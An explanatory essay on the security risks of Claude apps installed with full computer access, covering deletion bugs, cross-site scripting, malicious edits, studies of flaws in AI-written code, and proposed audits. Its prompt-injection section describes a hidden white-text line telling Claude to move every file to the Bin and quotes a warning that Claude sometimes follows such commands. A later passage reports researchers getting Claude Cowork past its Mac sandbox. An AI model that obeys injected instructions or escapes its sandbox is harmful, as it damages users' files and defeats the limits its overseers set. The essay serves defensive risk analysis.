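Professionals make such mistakes too. In January 2015, users of Valve's game program Steam found that its Linux version could delete all of a person's files. A script was supposed to empty Steam's own folder, but if it couldn't work out where that folder was, it ran the delete command on the whole disk. Valve had shipped the script with a warning comment, "Scary!", next to that command.

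The permission levels limit this danger well for most apps. A timer at the default level, for example, can't delete anything by itself. But once an app has full access, the other rules offer little protection. The authorship rule lets users approve their own apps, including one that contains a mistake. The version rule makes Claude ask again after an edit, but the mistake may have been there from the start.

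The remaining precautions are up to the user, who can first run the app on a folder of copies that includes two files with the same name. They can also ask Claude to make the app list every planned change and wait for a click. This lets them spot a wrong folder before any files move and keeps most of the convenience of a file organiser.

### A flaw that an outsider can use

The next danger is a flaw that does no harm until someone exploits it. The classic example for web pages is cross-site scripting. A page displays text from someone else, and because of a programming error the browser runs part of that text as code.

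The shop's order tracker displays text from emails, and anyone can send the shop an email. Strangers can also get text into Storage Lens, even though it only reads the disk, because it displays file names and other people choose the names of files the user downloads. A kitchen timer displays nothing from outside, so a stranger can't use it to attack the computer.

The app's permissions determine what the attacker's code could do. At the default level, the code is confined much as it would be on a website. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes Anthropic's 2024 explanation that artifacts ran in an isolated frame, in a separate process, with strict limits on the sites they could contact. The isolation protected the user's main Claude session from a malicious artifact. If the current version works similarly, an attack on a default-level order tracker might expose the orders but not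 a tax return stored elsewhere on the owner's computer.

With full computer access, the same flaw is much worse. The attacker's code runs as part of the app and has the app's permissions, so nothing prompts Claude to show a new request. The code could read the tax return or start another program.

This has happened in programs built from web pages. In May 2018, security researchers found that Signal's desktop app, an Electron program for private messages, would run web code placed in a message. Signal fixed it quickly. Its developers specialize in security and anyone can inspect their code, which suggests that the error is easy to make. Signal also had people to report the flaw to, while an app with one user has nobody looking for flaws except, perhaps, that user.

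### A harmful change by someone else

An app that is safe when installed may become unsafe later. On a Team plan, a colleague with editing rights, or someone who has stolen that colleague's password, could add code that copies files.

Anthropic's rules deal with this danger more directly than with the others. On personal plans, an outsider's app can't have full access. In an organisation, any edit cancels the permission until the user approves the new version.

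The approval step is the weak point, because an employee who sees the request after an update has to decide whether to trust a change they can't read. Claude Code, a similar system, used to ask programmers for permission at each step, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that they approved about 93% of the requests. People paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

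Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't in itself a failure. Claude Code also requested permission far more often than an installed app does. But the version rule triggers a request after every edit, even a change of font, and a person who has clicked "Allow" twenty times for their own edits is likely to click it again for a colleague's. Asking the colleague what changed would be a better check and would take a minute.

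Code that an app loads from another website can change without even this request. More than 100,000 websites loaded a small piece of helper code from polyfill.io, a service that web developers had trusted for years. A new owner took over the address, and in June 2024 the security company Sansec reported that polyfill.io was sending malicious code to some of the sites' visitors, although the sites' own developers had changed nothing. If an installed app with full access had loaded the same code, that code could have reached the user's files.

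### Instructions hidden in what Claude reads

Prompt injection is an attack on the AI model, and it can work even when the app's code has no flaws. Somebody hides instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

For example, a file organiser might send Claude the text of each new document and ask where it belongs. One document might contain a line in tiny white letters telling Claude to put everything in the Bin. Claude should treat that line as part of the document, and usually will, but Anthropic does not promise this. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* quotes a warning to developers that Claude will sometimes "follow commands found in content even when they conflict with your instructions".

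That warning is about computer use, in which Claude operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. AppleInsider's *Anthropic's Claude can control your Mac by pretending it's a human user* reports that when Anthropic brought computer use to Macs in March 2026, it advised people to begin with programs they trusted and to avoid sensitive data. An installed app gives Claude less freedom, because the app's code determines what happens to Claude's answer.

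The app's design therefore matters. If the organiser accepts only five folders as answers from Claude, a hidden instruction can at worst send a document to the wrong folder. If the app runs any command Claude sends back, a hidden instruction could make it do anything a command can do.

Anthropic's rules limit what Claude can do if it is misled. For example, a hidden instruction can't make the order tracker send email if the shop's owner has told Claude to ask first or has turned off that tool. But no permission rule checks the text an app reads, and full access removes most of the limits on what Claude can do after reading it.

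In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for AI tools: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The order tracker handles private orders and reads strangers' emails, so its owner should be careful about any change that lets it send information out. Storage Lens, as Viticci built it, doesn't need to send anything to Claude or anyone else.

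### How often AI-written code has security flaws

The dispute is about whether code that an AI wrote and nobody read is safe enough to be given full access to a computer. No published measurements cover installed apps. Since 2025, researchers and security companies have measured the safety of other AI-written code in short exercises, whole programs built for a test, and applications that people had put online.

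Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave more than 100 AI models 80 short exercises for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. In each exercise, the model had to complete a piece of a program, which it could do safely or with a well-known flaw. The instructions did not mention security. An automatic scanner found a flaw in 45% of the answers. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often than older and smaller ones, but their code was no more secure.

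Models usually avoided SQL injection, in which text typed by a stranger becomes a database command, but 86% of their answers to the cross-site scripting exercises were unsafe. Cross-site scripting is the flaw that matters most for an installed app, though a short exercise may exaggerate the failure rate because the model isn't shown whether another part of the program makes the text safe first.

For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 392 server programs, which handle requests and store data for online services, and then attacked the ones that worked. The best model in the first results, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in 62% of cases. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the working programs. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it proves that somebody could exploit the flaw.

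In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave AI agents 200 feature requests from the history of real software projects. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its answers both worked and were secure. The researchers had chosen requests where a human programmer had once introduced a security flaw, so the tasks were unusually risky and the result does not mean that nine in ten AI-written programs are unsafe. Giving the agents hints about the likely flaw did not solve the problem.

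A test with complete applications had a more mixed result. In December 2025 the security company Tenzai had five coding agents, including Claude Code, build the same three web applications. It found 69 flaws in the 15 applications, some critical. Many involved permissions, such as whether one customer could see another's order. Tenzai found no exploitable cross-site scripting or SQL injection flaws.

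This result is hard to reconcile with Veracode's 86%. They may differ because agents that build a whole application tend to use ready-made frameworks such as React, which make outside text safe to display by default. If so, the result is less reassuring for installed apps than it looks. Storage Lens uses no framework, so Claude itself had to make every file name safe to display.

Published applications also have many flaws. In 2025 the security company Escape scanned about 5,600 vibe-coded applications on the open internet and reported more than 2,000 serious weaknesses, over 400 exposed passwords and keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. Some applications probably had several problems, so these totals don't show what share were unsafe. An earlier check of 1,645 applications made with Lovable, a prompt-to-app tool, found that 170, about one in ten, let strangers read data they should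 not have seen.

Researchers at Georgia Tech searched the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for flaws they could trace to AI-written code. They found 6 in January 2026 and 35 in March. The rise may only mean that programmers were using AI for more of their code, and the count misses flaws from the many AI tools that leave no trace. But it confirms that such flaws get into software people use.

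### Which results carry over to installed apps

Most of these measurements concern online services, where any stranger can try the login page. An installed app has no public address, and Anthropic provides the login and the storage. But an installed app with full access runs on the computer that holds its owner's documents, rather than on a company's server.

| Flaw | In an online service | In an installed app |
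| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check on who may see a record | Strangers read other people's data | Mostly a risk in shared storage |
| Password or key left in the code | Strangers use the owner's paid services | Less likely, because the app uses each person's Claude account |
| SQL injection | Strangers read or change the database | Unlikely, because most artifacts don't have their own database |
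| Cross-site scripting | An attacker acts as the visitor on that one site | With full access, an attacker may reach files and programs |
| Careless handling of file names or commands | Damage to the company's server | With full access, damage to the owner's files |

The Lovable and Escape results therefore carry over least, because they mainly concern databases that app makers left open, a mistake that is difficult to make with a private tool. Veracode's result on cross-site scripting carries over most, because the flaw is in the page, which Claude writes. *BaxBench* is in between. Its databases and logins have no counterpart in Storage Lens, but some of its attacks exploited careless handling of files and commands, which a file organiser could also get wrong.

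Nearly all of these tests used models that are now at least a year old. Claude Opus 5.5 builds working apps far more reliably than those models did, and it may well write safer code. But its reliability isn't enough to show that its code is safer, because the models Veracode tested got better at writing working code without getting better at security. Someone would have to repeat the security tests with current models to find out.

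The percentages give an owner reason to be cautious about an app, but they are less useful for predicting whether that particular app is flawed. It is reasonable to assume that an app which displays text from strangers might have a security hole, and to deny it full access. The percentages are little help in judging the risk of accidents such as overwritten photos, which none of these studies were designed to measure.

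### Incidents since the release

In the first two weeks after "Install as app" was released, no one appears to have publicly reported a flaw in it or a loss of files through it, and Tsai's impostor remains hypothetical.

Two weeks is a short time, and many users will have started with apps that need few permissions. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and wait for a fix before they publish, so a flaw might exist that only Anthropic and its finder know about. Lost files could also go unreported, because someone whose own app deletes a folder of photos may blame themselves and tell nobody.

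In July 2026 security researchers showed that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could get past the barrier meant to limit its access to a Mac, and Anthropic "partially mitigated the issue", according to *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Nothing connects that flaw to installed apps, but it supports Tsai's objection to relying on Anthropic's barriers alone.

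Mac users were already familiar with the wider question. In October 2026 the Mac blog Eclectic Light asked whether people should give Full Disk Access to AI agents such as Meta's Muse app, because that access exposes all their most sensitive secrets.

### The case for the defence

Defenders can argue that few apps need full access. Timers, flashcards, meal planners and order trackers all work without it, so most of the critics' case doesn't apply to them. Anthropic describes the functions at the middle level as ones "that Claude can tightly control", and a badly written app can at worst annoy the user with notifications.

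The authorship rule also blocks a common way of spreading harmful software. A criminal can't publish a free photo organiser as an artifact and wait for thousands of strangers to give it full access, because Claude doesn't allow this on personal plans. The criminal would have to persuade each victim to have Claude build the program, perhaps by publishing a prompt for people to paste. This could work, but Claude would be writing the harmful code itself and might refuse.

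Without a homemade app, someone who wants to tidy a messy disk may download a free utility from a website they have never heard of. They haven't read that code either, and its maker may have a reason to spy on them. Apple's notarization scans Mac programs for known malicious software, but it doesn't test whether a program will overwrite photos. A homemade organiser at least has no hidden owner who profits from the user's data.

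This argument is strong when the alternative is an unknown free utility and weak when it is an established one. If 50,000 people have used a disk tool for ten years, they have already found most of its worst mistakes. An installed app has no such history, and its owner has to find the mistakes alone. Because Claude's code varies from one attempt to the next, an attacker can't use one flaw against everybody, but fixing one app doesn't fix the others.

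Users who don't read code can still have it reviewed by opening a new conversation and asking Claude, or another company's AI, to look for anything that could delete the wrong file or run outside text as code. This may catch mistakes missed the first time. However, a review by the same model isn't independent, and a clean report doesn't prove that the app is safe.

The defence is convincing for the lower permission levels. At the highest level, it is reasonable if the owner has backups and the tool never handles anything from strangers. It is weakest for an app that has full access, reads incoming email and can contact other websites, because a single malicious email could cause the app to send the owner's files to an attacker. The owner could instead split the work between two apps, one that reads email at the default level and one that sorts files and has no access to messages.

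### What would settle the dispute

An audit could answer much of this within a few months. Researchers would ask a random sample of users for permission to inspect, say, 300 apps that have full access. Security experts would first run each app on a test computer with awkward conditions such as duplicate file names, empty folders, and a full disk. They would then try to attack the app through any outside text it displays or sends to Claude, and record which attacks reached a file the app was not meant to touch.

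The same experts should run the same tests on popular utilities that do the same jobs. Without that comparison, a finding that 8% of installed apps can lose files would be hard to judge. If the utilities lost files about as often, the critics' complaint would apply to software in general. If the installed apps did much worse, Anthropic would have good reason to restrict full access or check the code before granting it.

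Tsai's objection needs a separate test of the Claude desktop app. Outside researchers would install one app with full access and one without, then check whether the second could gain access reserved for the first. They would also try to pass off an ordinary program as an installed app. One success in either attempt would prove Tsai right about the risk. Repeated failures by capable people would make the shared access easier to accept, but the testing would have to continue because Anthropic updates the desktop app often.

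A record of incidents would take longer but might be more persuasive. Anthropic could publish how many apps have full access, how many reports it receives of lost or stolen files, and how quickly it repairs each fault. The number of apps is essential because ten reports of lost files would be alarming among 1,000 apps but much less so among a million.
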